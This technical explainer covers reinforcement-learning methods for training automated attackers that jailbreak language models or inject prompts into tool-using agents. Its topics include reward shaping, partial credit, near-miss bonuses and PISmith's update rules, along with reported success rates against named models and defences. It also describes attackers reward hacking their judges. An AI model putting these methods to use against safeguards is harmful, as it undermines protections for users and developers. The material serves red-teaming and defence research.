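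He and colleagues tested the link between attacks and robustness more directly. They collected successful attacks from RL-Hammer and PISmith against the same models, trained defenders on each collection, and tested the defenders against three attack methods that were in neither collection. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, PISmith broke 69% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer broke 33%. Yet the strongest unseen attack succeeded 47.5% of the time against the defender trained by reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, and only 27.5% of the time against the one trained on RL-Hammer's.

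PISmith's attacks produced the less robust defender in three of four such comparisons. Each test had only 40 tasks, though. The one large gap is 19 tasks against 11, and the other three are one or two tasks. He et al. think the likely cause is that both attackers reuse a few strategies. They measured how well the strategies in each collection accounted for attacks from an unseen method, and found that the score soon stopped improving as the collections grew. If they are right, a high attack success rate in training doesn't guarantee a robust defender either, because an attacker can keep succeeding with one strategy and leave the defender exposed to others.

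### Checks that separate the explanations

An attacker may score zero because the test is faulty. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), both trained and untrained attackers scored zero on some goals because the program that prepared the prompts had changed the goals' meaning. Nasr and colleagues had to exclude some goals when testing the Protect AI filter because it deleted the secret that the attack was meant to steal. Reading a sample of failed attempts is an easy way to catch such faults.

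Once the test is sound, the most direct check for hidden weaknesses is to freeze the defender and test it against a new attacker. Yu and colleagues did this with MAGIC's defender, using 600 harmful requests. MAGIC's own attacker succeeded 3.8% of the time after 300 training steps. The same kind of model with no attack training succeeded 10.5% of the time, and an attacker from their own system, DACE, succeeded 16.3% of the time. MAGIC's attacker also became worse at attacking four defenders it had not encountered in training. Its average success rate against them fell from 44% at step 150 to 14% at step 300, below the untrained attacker's 33%.

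The 3.8% was low both because MAGIC's attacker had declined badly and because its defender was hard to break. Even the best attacker managed only 16.3% against it. Testing only the matched pair would not have shown how much each cause contributed.

DACE's trained attacker succeeded against DACE's defender 5.3% of the time but averaged 68% against the four unfamiliar models, so Yu and colleagues attribute the low rate to a strong defender rather than a weak attacker. That explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because the untrained attacker succeeded against the same defender 10.3% of the time, nearly twice as often. Some attacks evidently still worked, and training had led DACE's attacker away from them.

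If a fresh attacker succeeds, the defender has a weakness that the original attacker missed, but a fresh attacker that fails may have stalled for the same reason. For example, another run of plain GRPO against Meta-SecAlign-8B might well have produced another figure near 5%. Failure is stronger evidence that the defender is robust if the same training method has already beaten other strong defenders.

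If every trained attacker would stall against a defender, a different attack method may still find weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues could compare people with their search attack in 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. This comparison favours the humans because up to 500 people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

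A different method can also reach weaknesses that the trained attacker could not find. DACE trains on single messages, and in its saved rounds each attacker succeeded only 1.6% to 3.4% of the time against the defender from the same round. When Yu and colleagues switched to attacks spread over a whole conversation, 79% of 158 harmful requests got through in at least one of ten attempts. This was down from 95% before training, but the model was still not robust. The result doesn't show that DACE's attacker had stalled, because it could still have been learning well within single messages. A test for stalling has to use an alternative method that works under the same limits as the attacker.

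Giving the attacker more attempts helps distinguish attacks it rarely produces from attacks it never produces. If each of plain GRPO's attempts against Meta-SecAlign-8B had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed on 40% of goals (1 − 0.95^10). The measured figure was 13%, so successes were concentrated on certain goals, either because those goals were easier or because the attacker kept repeating itself. More of the same attempts would add little on the remaining goals.

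How the attacker spends the budget matters too. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker that sees the defender's response and revises its attack succeeds more often than one that makes the same number of independent attempts, especially when that number is large. Nasr and colleagues allowed their search 800 queries per scenario, but it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. They suspect that several parallel searches would work better than one long search. If success stops rising with the budget, the search has stopped finding new attacks that work, but the defender may still have weaknesses.

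A fourth check uses saved checkpoints and needs no new training. The developer runs attackers from different stages against defenders from different stages, which separates the two models' progress. If later attackers do better against a fixed early defender, the attacker has kept learning even though its success rate against defenders from the same stage is flat. In DACE, Yu and colleagues found that later attackers did better against every saved defender, and later defenders did better against every saved attacker. Wallace and colleagues ran a similar comparison for GPT-Red.

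Replaying old attacks also shows whether the defender has forgotten how to resist them. When Yu and colleagues removed the part of DACE that keeps retraining the defender on past attacks, early attacks succeeded 3.4 times as often as in the full system. But replaying every checkpoint from a run won't reveal a weakness that no attacker in that run came near.

### When a low rate reflects real robustness

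Some defenders are hard to break, so a low attack success rate doesn't always mean the attacker has stalled. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, the search attack always succeeded against an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini. With Spotlighting added, the rates were 99% and 47%. The attack and budget were the same, so GPT-5 Mini was probably the more robust model. Nasr and colleagues still expect a larger budget would break it.

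The evidence of robustness is stronger for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues let GPT-Red test and revise its attacks on the model, but GPT-Red's success rate stayed below 4%. GPT-Red reliably breaks OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5, so its low success rate here can't be due to never having learned to attack. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a collection people wrote for a 2025 competition, except one that the grader had wrongly counted as a success.

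Neither test rules out blind spots in the attacker. GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so it may be strongest against the methods GPT-Red uses most. The human attacks were replayed unchanged, so the people who wrote them couldn't adapt them to the new model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't try.

If 1,000 independent attacks by one attacker all fail, that attacker's success rate is probably below 0.3%, because at 0.3%, 1,000 straight failures would happen only about 5% of the time. This bound doesn't cover attacks that the attacker never writes. No finite search can cover every possible attack, which is why Nasr and colleagues say that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

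Robustness can sometimes come from a system's design. Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted content. An injection can't change a plan that is already fixed, so in most of the study's scenarios the attack was bound to fail, however good the attacker was. This design works only for the limited set of tasks that an agent can plan without first reading the content.

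## Partial credit for attacks that fail

A success-only reward gives zero both to an attack that the defender refused outright and to one that drew out half of the harmful answer. Partial credit replaces that zero with a grade for how far the defender's response went toward the harmful answer. Attacks on the same goal can then earn different rewards even if none succeeds, so GRPO can learn from the group.

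The grade can come from a classifier, a rubric, separate scores for each turn of a conversation, or the probability that the defender assigns to a chosen output. Some of these grades can still rank attacks when the defender refuses nearly everything, but an attacker can easily raise some of them without getting closer to success.

### Classifier probabilities

A classifier usually reports a probability, which developers turn into a yes or a no. The probability itself can serve as a graded reward without extra computation. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, trained attackers this way against GPT-4 Turbo. A language model wrote a yes-or-no question for each goal, such as whether the response urges daily exercise (a harmless stand-in for an injected instruction). The reward for success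 was the probability that a judge model assigned to "yes".

For prompt injection, this question was the only measure of success. The trained attackers succeeded on 32% to 42% of attempts, depending on the version, compared with 2% for an untrained model.

For jailbreaks, the team averaged the probability from the question about the attack's goal with a score from OpenAI's Moderation API, a general classifier for harmful text. An attack that produces harmful text unrelated to its goal can therefore still earn half the maximum reward, and the attackers mostly learned to produce such text. One version succeeded 89% of the time by the Moderation API's standard but only 15% by the question about its goal. Two others succeeded 79% and 86% of the time by the API's standard but only about 3% by the question.

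### Rubric scores

In AdvGRPO, GPT-4.1 acts as the judge and rates each response from 0 to 10 on three points: intent alignment (a), or how well the response addresses the harmful goal; harm (c); and detail (d). Bullwinkel and colleagues combine the ratings into one reward:

a(c + d) / 200

The highest possible score is 10 × 20 / 200, or 1. Suppose the attacker makes four attempts at a goal and all of them fail, with these invented ratings:

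| Defender's response | a | c | d | Success-only reward | Graded reward | Advantage from graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.82 |
| Detailed but off-topic | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | −0.82 |
| General remarks on the topic | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Partial help, key steps missing | 6 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.63 |

With the success-only reward, every advantage is zero. The graded rewards have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.122, so the update makes the fourth attack more likely and the first two less likely. The third attack earns some credit, but its advantage is zero because its reward equals the group mean.

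The off-topic answer gets no credit because the rubric multiplies by a. If the rubric instead added the three ratings and divided by 30, that answer would score 0.30, the same as the general remarks. The attacker could then earn reward by getting long answers to harmless questions.

The sum inside the brackets is more lenient. A harmless response can score up to 0.5 if the judge considers it detailed and fully on topic. This may help a weak attacker get started, but it also rewards the attacker for answers that the defender may be right to give.

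A rubric helps only while the defender's responses to failed attacks vary. If the defender flatly refuses four attacks, all four still score zero and the attacker gets no learning signal. Co-training tends to remove that variation. Because AdvGRPO's rewards are exactly opposed, its defender loses reward for each piece of partial help that gives the attacker credit. If the defender learns to refuse everything in the same few words, the attacker will again have no learning signal, even with the rubric.

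Errors by the judge become a problem at that point. If the judge mistakenly gives one of four identical refusals a 1 for intent and a 1 for detail, that refusal's reward is only 0.005, but its advantage is 1.73, which is higher than the partial help's advantage in the table. The larger ε of 0.1 that the Commonwealth Bank team used would reduce this false advantage to 0.04 and leave the partial help with 0.90.

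Judges make errors large enough to matter here. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compared their judge with three human annotators on 100 responses. Its scores for how fully a response met the original request correlated well with the human average (0.84) but were off by 0.17 on average, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. The refusal and the general remarks in the table are only 0.10 apart.

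CHASE's own reward gives no credit for any refusal. It multiplies three quantities:

(1 − r) × (s + c) / 2 × I

Here r is 1 if the defender refuses and 0 otherwise, s is how specific the answer is, c is how convincing it is, and I is how well it meets the original request. The score separates weak answers from strong ones, but it is zero for every refused attack. The human annotators gave a flat refusal 0 out of 5 and a refusal that acknowledged the topic 1 out of 5. The factor (1 − r) discards that difference, which might have been the only signal left against a strong defender.

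### Scores for each turn of a conversation

If an attack takes several messages, a single reward at the end doesn't show which message helped. AdvGRPO scores the defender's reply after every turn and treats each turn as a separate training example. With four conversations per goal and up to three turns in each, a group can contain up to 12 scored examples. The attacker can still learn from a failed conversation if one of its turns drew partial help.

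Under this scoring, though, a message that prepares for a later success gets almost no reward if the immediate reply is a refusal. AdvGRPO partly compensates by having the judge also rate the attacker's messages as a series, including how well they build on each other.

After training on conversations, AdvGRPO's 14-billion-parameter attacker broke GPT-4.1 on 91% of HarmBench goals, up from 60% before training. An earlier system, SEMA, whose attacker writes every message in advance without seeing the replies, reached 84.5% with the same base model. SEMA did slightly better on AdvBench, with 92.5% to AdvGRPO's 90%. The systems differ in more than their scoring, so these results don't show how much scoring each turn contributed.

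Nasr and colleagues instead counted only the best-scoring of the five rounds in which their reinforcement learning attacker could revise an attack. An early failure therefore did not lower the attacker's reward if it led to a better attack later.

### The likelihood of a target output

Refusals with identical wording can still differ in how close the defender came to answering. A likelihood score measures this by the probability the defender assigns to a chosen output, such as a phrase the attack is meant to elicit. An attack that raises this probability from one in a million to one in a thousand earns more credit, even though the defender still refuses. To compute this score, the developer needs access to the defender's word probabilities, which outside testers often lack.

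Nasr and colleagues used likelihood scores to train attackers against several of the 12 defences they tested. For RPO and Circuit Breakers, they combined the likelihood of a harmful target text with a score from a safety classifier. For Data Sentinel, they added a term for the secret key that the defence's second model is supposed to repeat. The sudden breakthrough against Data Sentinel came from training on these graded scores.

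Against StruQ, Nasr and colleagues based the attacker's reward only on the likelihood of a target phrase. The attacker raised this reward by repeating a string many times, which made the defender more likely to echo it. This exploited a general tendency of language models and revealed little about the defence. It is an example of reward hacking, which means raising a measured reward without achieving what it is meant to measure. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, so the 100% success rate they report against StruQ shouldn't depend on this trick.

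One search attack did not use likelihood as a score because its developers considered it uninformative in that setting. A yes-or-no score would have reduced the search to random guessing, so they had a separate model rate each attempt from 1 to 10. The attacker received that rating along with the defender's actual output.

### Scoring the attacker's own prompt

Another way to tell refused attacks apart is to grade what the attacker wrote. AdvGRPO's prompt score has the same form as its attack score:

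faithfulness × (strategy + coherence) / 200

The judge rates from 0 to 10 how faithful the prompt is to the goal, how well it follows the assigned strategy, and how coherent it is. Multiplying by the faithfulness rating discourages the attacker from switching to an easier goal. The program also sets the score to zero if the prompt's formatting suggests that the attacker has answered the harmful request itself, as it often did in conversations.

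Attackers that reason before writing get a third score, for their reasoning, to discourage them from refusing the task. The untrained Qwen3.5-9B model succeeded on none of the AdvBench goals against GPT-4.1, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that such models often recognise the task as adversarial and censor themselves. The reasoning score is close to zero when that happens. It began to rise after about ten training steps, and the trained attacker succeeded on 79% of the goals. No comparison run left out the reasoning score, so how much it contributed to the improvement is unknown.

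The prompt score has half the weight of the attack score, but ordinary GRPO can still let it dominate. Suppose the four prompts in the earlier example score 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5. The first is well written and faithful to the goal but draws a flat refusal, while the second has drifted to another subject. GRPO would add half of each prompt score to the attack score and then normalise the totals. *GDPO* normalises the two scores separately within the group and then adds them with the same weights:

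| Defender's response | Attack score | Prompt score | Add, then normalise (GRPO) | Normalise, then add (GDPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 0 | 0.9 | 0.53 | −0.11 |
| Detailed but off-topic | 0 | 0.1 | −1.60 | −1.52 |
| General remarks on the topic | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial help, key steps missing | 0.30 | 0.5 | 1.07 | 1.63 |

GRPO reinforces an attack that the defender flatly refused and ranks it above one that got the defender to discuss the topic, because the prompt scores are much more spread out than the attack scores. With GDPO, the refused attack falls below average.

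Adding the scores before normalizing them can also erase differences. An attack score of 0.30 with a prompt score of 0.1 gives the same total as an attack score of 0.10 with a prompt score of 0.5. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, calls this reward collapse. Even with GDPO, the training signal still comes only from the prompt score if all four attack scores are equal.

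Bullwinkel and colleagues tested GDPO by replacing it with a weighted sum and co-training three times with different random seeds. The table gives attack success rates against the resulting defenders, with the standard deviation over the three runs:

| Test set | With GDPO | Without GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 4.9% ± 1.2 | 5.9% ± 5.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 1.9% ± 0.6 | 2.1% ± 1.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 30.4% ± 14.9 |
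| DAN | 22.9% ± 5.8 | 27.3% ± 4.3 |

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the increases on WildJailbreak and DAN as sharp. But the WildJailbreak gap is 8.6 points, and the runs without GDPO had a standard deviation of 14.9, so a single bad run could account for much of the gap. Runs without GDPO varied more on three of the four test sets, which suggests that GDPO makes training more consistent, but three runs are too few to settle this either. The experiment also provides little evidence about partial credit, because both versions used graded scores.

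### GPT-Red's two kinds of reward

OpenAI's GPT-Red gets a graded reward for jailbreaks, but it gets a reward for prompt injections only when they succeed. The jailbreak rubric measures how close the defender's answer comes to a maximally harmful answer for the relevant policy. The attacker trains to raise this score and the defender trains to lower it.

Wallace and colleagues added two filters to prevent reward hacking. The first rejects attacks in which the attacker supplies the forbidden content and asks only for a superficial change, such as a translation. The defender's output would be harmful, detailed and on topic, so it could get full marks under a rubric that covers only the response, although the user would learn nothing new. The second filter rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible user conversation.

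For prompt injections, the attacker earns reward only if its final attack achieves the goal and follows the rules, for example by changing only the text it is allowed to edit. A success-only reward probably suits injections better than jailbreaks, because a program can often check whether an agent leaked a file or revealed a PIN, while the harm in an answer varies in degree.

GPT-Red still gets graded information about its injections. When it tests a draft, it can see the defender's response, often with word probabilities and feedback from judges. It can use this information to improve the attack, but raising a phrase's likelihood by repeating it would bring no reward unless the final attack worked.

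Wallace and colleagues don't compare the two kinds of reward on the same task. Most of their published results are for prompt injection, and they say GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks. As a result, there is little evidence on how well the rubric works.

### When extra reward changes the best attack

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards a developer can add without changing the best policy, meaning the way of acting that earns the most reward in the long run. Their method, potential-based shaping, assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every situation s. Moving from situation s to situation s′ then earns an extra reward of

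F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1, all rewards count equally.

Suppose the potential measures how far the defender has gone towards a harmful answer. It is 0 at the start of a conversation, 0.2 after the first reply and 0.5 after the second, and it returns to 0 when the conversation ends. With γ = 1, the extra rewards are 0.2, 0.3 and −0.5, which add up to zero. The attacker gets credit for progress but loses the same amount at the end, so it gains overall only if the attack succeeds.

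Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy unless the developer knows more about the task. In a well-known case, a simulated cyclist earned reward for moving towards its destination and learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward again on each lap.

Potential-based shaping doesn't provide a training signal when every single-message attack in a group fails. Each attack has only a start and an end, so the extra reward is −Φ(start), which is the same for every attack on that goal. GRPO cancels it by subtracting the group average. Partial credit is useful because failed attacks keep some of it, but shaping's guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same depends on those attacks ending with no net credit.

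Rubric scores therefore usually lack this guarantee. For example, one attack might get a complete answer 30% of the time and a flat refusal otherwise, while another always gets an answer worth 0.5. A success-only reward gives the first attack an average of 0.30 and the second 0, whereas the rubric gives them 0.30 and 0.50. An attacker trained on the rubric may settle on the second attack, which would never supply a training example if the developer keeps only full successes.

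This isn't always a mistake. If half an answer is already dangerous, the rubric matches the developer's aim better than a strict threshold does. The risk is greatest when developers use the rubric only to guide the attacker towards full success.

### More successes with less harm

CHASE shows how much a count of successful attacks can differ from a measure of harm. Markasserithodi and colleagues ran three rounds in which they trained an attacker and then trained the defender on its successful attacks, carrying the updated models into the next round. They measured how often the attacker avoided a refusal and how harmful the answers were, using a score that is zero for a refusal and otherwise depends on how convincing and specific the answer is. Dividing the harm score by the non-refusal rate gives the average harm of the answers that weren't refusals.

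| Round | Raw success rate | Graded harm | Harm per answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

The defender refused less often, but its answers contained much less harmful material. A developer who looked only at the success rate would wrongly think the attacker was winning. Markasserithodi and colleagues conclude that the attacker could no longer get past the defender while preserving the original request.

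The defender became more robust. Against five attack methods that weren't used in its training, average graded harm fell from 0.479 before training to 0.272, 0.162 and 0.115 after rounds one, two and three. This probably explains much of the fall in the attacker's harm score. The attacker may also have learned to settle for weak answers, since CHASE's reward gives some credit for them but none for refusals. Testing the third attacker against the first defender would help separate the two explanations, but the published results pair each attacker only with the defender it trained against.

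CHASE also gives the defender partial credit. On harmful requests, the defender gets 0 for complying and at least 0.55 for refusing, with up to 0.45 more for a well-reasoned refusal that points the user to safe information. Rewards can therefore still differ within a group in which the defender always refuses, which gives it something to learn from. If the defender always complies, all its rewards are zero and, like a stalled attacker, it gets no learning signal from the group.

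### Graded and success-only rewards compared

The most direct comparison comes from Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML. Their attacker is a small neural network that chooses among five ways of rewriting a prompt, such as shortening or rephrasing it, and a helper language model does the rewriting. They trained the network with PPO against four fixed models.

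Their graded ("dense") reward measures how similar the target's response is in meaning to a reference answer from a model without safety training. The success-only ("sparse") reward is 1 if the similarity exceeds 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The table shows attack success rates over five random seeds, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Target | Unaltered requests | Success-only reward | Graded reward |
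|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.8% | 32.4% (26.5–38.2) | 36.8% (35.2–38.4) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 31.4% (28.8–34.0) | 35.2% (33.8–36.6) |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.3% | 63.1% (57.2–69.0) | 46.4% (44.6–48.2) |
| Tiny Aya | 38.8% | 59.2% (54.5–64.0) | 49.4% (47.4–51.3) |

The graded reward did slightly better against the two Llama models, but the intervals overlap. The success-only reward did clearly better against the other two. Mohammedalamen and colleagues suggest that graded rewards help against models that refuse often, where successes are too rare to learn from, and can mislead the attacker against easier models. The results partly fit this explanation, but Qwen3 4B resisted the unaltered requests at least as well as the larger Llama model, and the success-only reward still worked much better against it. The deciding factor is probably how often the attacker succeeds once it starts rewriting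 prompts.

A second experiment supports their explanation better. When they added safeguard models that screened both prompts and responses, the graded reward outperformed the success-only reward for every combination of target and safeguard. These runs stopped at 10,000 steps because of their cost, so they don't show whether the success-only attackers would have caught up.

Similarity to a reference answer is also a crude way to grade attacks. Against Tiny Aya, the attacker rewarded only for success raised the success rate from 38.8% to 59.2%, but average similarity rose only from 0.64 to 0.68. A score that changes so little between failure and success gives an attacker poor guidance. Some of the reference answers may also be refusals, which could inflate the measured success rates.

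Adding a bonus of 10 or 20 to the graded reward when similarity passed a threshold brought no measurable gain. Subtracting 1 from every reward made the attacker worse, especially against Qwen3 4B. The subtraction made the reward harder to learn from without changing the best policy, since each episode had a fixed number of steps and every total fell by the same amount.

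## Bonuses for near misses and extra weight on rare successes

Most kinds of partial credit stop helping once the defender refuses every attack in the same few words. Developers have two other ways to train an attacker when almost all its attacks fail. They can give a bonus for near misses, which are failed attacks that look closer to success than the rest. Or they can give failures no reward and put more weight on the few successes during training.

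A near-miss bonus can produce a learning signal even when every attack in a group fails, but it depends on a guess about what would have worked. Giving successes extra weight uses only recorded results, so it has no effect until an attack succeeds.

### How AutoInject rewards near misses

*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) presents AutoInject, which creates prompt injections against agents that use tools. An injection succeeds only if the agent calls the right tool with the right details, so nearly all early attempts fail. The attacker, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, writes a suffix of up to 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), which AutoInject adds to a fixed, hand-written injection. Training starts afresh for each pair of a user's task and an attacker's goal in AgentDojo, with at most 260 queries to the target per pair.

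Each training step has five parts:

1. The attacker writes eight suffixes for the pair.
2. The target agent runs once with each suffix. The program records whether the attack succeeded (s) and whether the agent finished the user's task (u).
3. A feedback model, usually GPT-4o-mini, compares each suffix with the reference, which is the best suffix so far. It reasons about which is likelier to work, then answers 1 for the new suffix or 0 for the reference. The comparison score c is the probability it gives to answering 1.
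4. The program adds up the rewards. If a suffix has the highest total yet, it becomes the new reference.
5. GRPO updates the attacker using the eight totals.

Training on a pair ends when a suffix achieves the attacker's goal and the agent also finishes the user's task, or when the budget runs out. The total reward is

r = 0.7s + 0.3u + w·c

The weight w starts at 0.8 and drops to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 after 10%, 30% and 50% of the budget. Chen and colleagues lower it so that the comparison guides the attacker early, when successes are rare, without outweighing real results later.

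Suppose four suffixes all fail, the agent finishes the user's task each time, and the feedback model compares all four with the same reference:

| Suffix | Comparison score | Reward at w = 0.8 | Reward at w = 0.1 | Advantage at either weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.32 | −1.18 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.34 | −0.39 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0 |
| D | 0.9 | 1.02 | 0.39 | 1.57 |

With a success-only reward, every advantage would be zero. Here the update makes D more likely and A and B less likely. D also becomes the reference if no earlier suffix has scored above 1.02.

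Lowering w doesn't change the advantages in this group, because GRPO's normalisation cancels the weight of a reward when nothing else varies. The weight matters only if s or u differs between suffixes. If D had also stopped the agent from finishing the user's task, its reward would be 0.72 at w = 0.8, still the highest of the four, but 0.09 at w = 0.1, the lowest. Its advantage would fall from 0.93 to −1.72. An injection that partly diverts the agent could easily disrupt the user's task, so late in training this reward may push the attacker away from some near misses.

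The falling weight w can also leave the reference out of date, because the published algorithm stores the reference's old total and doesn't recalculate it. After the first tenth of the budget, a failed suffix can earn at most 0.3 + 0.5, or 0.8. No later failure could then replace D, even if it came much closer to working.

### What the comparison reward adds

AutoInject did much better than AgentDojo's hand-written templates. The table also includes a search attack with the same reward and query budget. Instead of training a model, this attack randomly changes 30% of the best suffix's tokens at each step.

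| Target | Best template | Search attack | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 34.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.5% | 45.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.6% | 4.8% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.7% | 7.6% | 12.6% |

The first three rows cover all 949 task pairs. The Claude row covers only the 144 banking pairs, and Claude also had an external filter in front of it. The search attack is a fairer comparison than the templates, because AutoInject can adapt over 260 queries and the templates are fixed texts. Training helped most on Gemini 2.5 Flash and more than doubled the success rate on GPT-5-nano, but it made little difference on GPT-4.1-nano.

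AutoInject also broke the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign on seven of 32 difficult pairs, while the best template broke it on one.

These results don't show how much the near-miss bonus contributed, because the search attack used it too. Chen and colleagues tested this separately on the 144 banking pairs by removing the comparison reward, the training, or both:

| Version | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
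|---|---|---|
| Full AutoInject | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| Training without comparisons | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Comparisons without training | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Neither | 90.5% | 17.4% |

Against GPT-5-nano, adding comparisons to training raised the success rate by 11.6 points. Without training, the feedback model could only help choose which earlier suffix to show the attacker, which added two points. The comparisons therefore helped mainly as a training reward. Against GPT-4.1-nano, they added less than three points, probably because the attacker already succeeded often enough to learn without them.

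The size of the gain on GPT-5-nano is uncertain because, with 144 pairs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide: 29% to 45% with comparisons and 19% to 33% without them. The ablation also covered only banking, an easier part of the benchmark. AutoInject succeeded on 36.6% of banking pairs but 11.5% of all pairs, which implies a rate of about 7% outside banking if the two evaluations gave similar banking results. The ablation therefore doesn't cover the tasks where successes were rarest and a near-miss bonus should matter most.

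### The feedback model has to guess

AutoInject's feedback model receives only the two tasks and the two suffixes, not the agent's response. Its instructions include, among other criteria, a preference for suffixes that look more sophisticated. A suffix can look sophisticated and still have no effect on the agent, so the attacker may learn to write suffixes that GPT-4o-mini rates as likely to work instead of ones that do.

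When all eight suffixes fail, the attacker learns from a wrong guess as readily as it would learn from a real success.

The gain on GPT-5-nano suggests that the guesses were somewhat informative. A more direct test would be to collect pairs in which one suffix worked and the other failed, hide the results from the feedback model, and count how often it picked the one that worked. Chen and colleagues report attack success rates, not this accuracy. The test would have to include suffixes from late in training, because by then the attacker may have learned to exploit the feedback model's mistakes.

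Attackers exploit scores that don't quite match their goal. In early experiments for *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, attackers trained on a single goal with a detector's score as the reward typically wrote simpler attacks and did more reward hacking. The detector measured something slightly different from the attacker's assigned goal.

AutoInject limits this risk. An attacker gets at most about 32 groups of eight before it restarts on the next pair, a strong KL penalty keeps it close to its starting model, and real success always earns 0.7. In co-training, though, an attacker may train for hundreds of steps against a defender that keeps changing. If the defender learns to block an approach, a feedback model that never sees the responses has no basis for scoring that approach lower. AutoInject's targets were all fixed, so its results don't show how serious this problem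 would be.

Chen and colleagues withheld the responses because a real attacker often can't see what the agent writes after reading a poisoned email or web page. A developer training an attacker against its own model doesn't have this limit and could show the feedback model both responses, or a list of recent attacks with their outcomes. The responses would add little if they were identical refusals, but the list could still show which approaches the defender had learned to block.

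### PISmith's two rules

In PISmith, Yin and colleagues kept a success-only reward, with no credit for near misses, and changed the update in two ways. One change is meant to keep the attacker trying new things, and the other to make it learn more from attacks that succeed.

The first change is an entropy bonus that applies only when the attacker's output becomes too predictable. If H is the attacker's average entropy per token and r̄ is the average reward in the current training step, the bonus is

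b × H if H < 0.5, and 0 otherwise

where

b = 0.001 + 0.009 × (0.5 − r̄) / 0.5 if r̄ < 0.5, and 0.001 otherwise

The coefficient b is 0.01 when every attack fails and falls to 0.001 once half succeed, so the attacker has the strongest incentive to explore when it succeeds least. An entropy of 0.5 is about equivalent to choosing between 1.6 equally likely tokens at each step.

The cap at 0.5 prevents the attacker from raising its entropy until it writes gibberish. Without a cap, this could happen when successes are rare, because little else in the training objective opposes the bonus. PISmith also drops the KL penalty to let the attacker move away from its starting model.

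The second change multiplies the advantage of each successful attack by

m = 1 + 4 × (0.5 − r̄) / 0.5 if r̄ < 0.5, and 1 otherwise

Here r̄ is the share of attacks in the group that succeeded. The multiplier approaches 5 when successes are very rare and has no effect when at least half the attacks succeed. Failed attacks keep their ordinary advantages.

PISmith uses groups of 15. If one attack in a group succeeds, r̄ is 0.067 and m is 4.47:

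| | Plain GRPO | With PISmith's multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of the success | 3.74 | 16.71 |
| Advantage of each failure | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Sum over the group | 0 | 12.97 |

With the multiplier, the success has about four and a half times the combined weight of the 14 failures, so the update depends mostly on what worked. If the success rate is the same across the whole training step, b is 0.0088, and the bonus is 0.0035 at an entropy of 0.4 and zero at 0.6.

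If all 15 attacks fail, there is no successful attack to give extra weight, and every advantage is zero. Only the entropy bonus can still change the attacker. It makes the wording less predictable but gives no information about which wording might work. If entropy is already above the cap, the group has no effect.

The multiplier also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly marks one of 15 failed attacks as a success, that attack gets an advantage of 16.71, compared with 3.74 without the multiplier. False successes can outnumber real ones when the defender is strong, so developers need a very reliable judge or a second check on recorded successes.

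### How much each rule contributed

Yin and colleagues tested each rule by removing it and training an attacker against Meta-SecAlign-8B. The table gives the success rate of single attempts, averaged over 13 benchmarks:

| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO, with neither rule | 5% |
| Multiplier only | 9% |
| Entropy bonus only | 57% |
| Both | 87% |

The multiplier added only 4 points on its own but 30 points when the entropy bonus was also present. This fits Yin and colleagues' explanation that the bonus helps the attacker find successes and the multiplier helps it learn from them.

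Part of the 52-point difference between plain GRPO and the bonus alone may come from removing the KL penalty, which plain GRPO kept and PISmith drops. The results are also averages over benchmarks rather than over repeated training runs. When early progress depends on a few lucky successes, another run with the same settings could turn out quite differently.

PISmith's advantage was not limited to Meta-SecAlign. On InjecAgent, a benchmark that tests a single decision by a tool-using agent, it helped most where plain GRPO did worst:

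| Target | Plain GRPO | PISmith |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 6% | 99% |
| GPT-5-nano | 11% | 95% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 61% | 100% |

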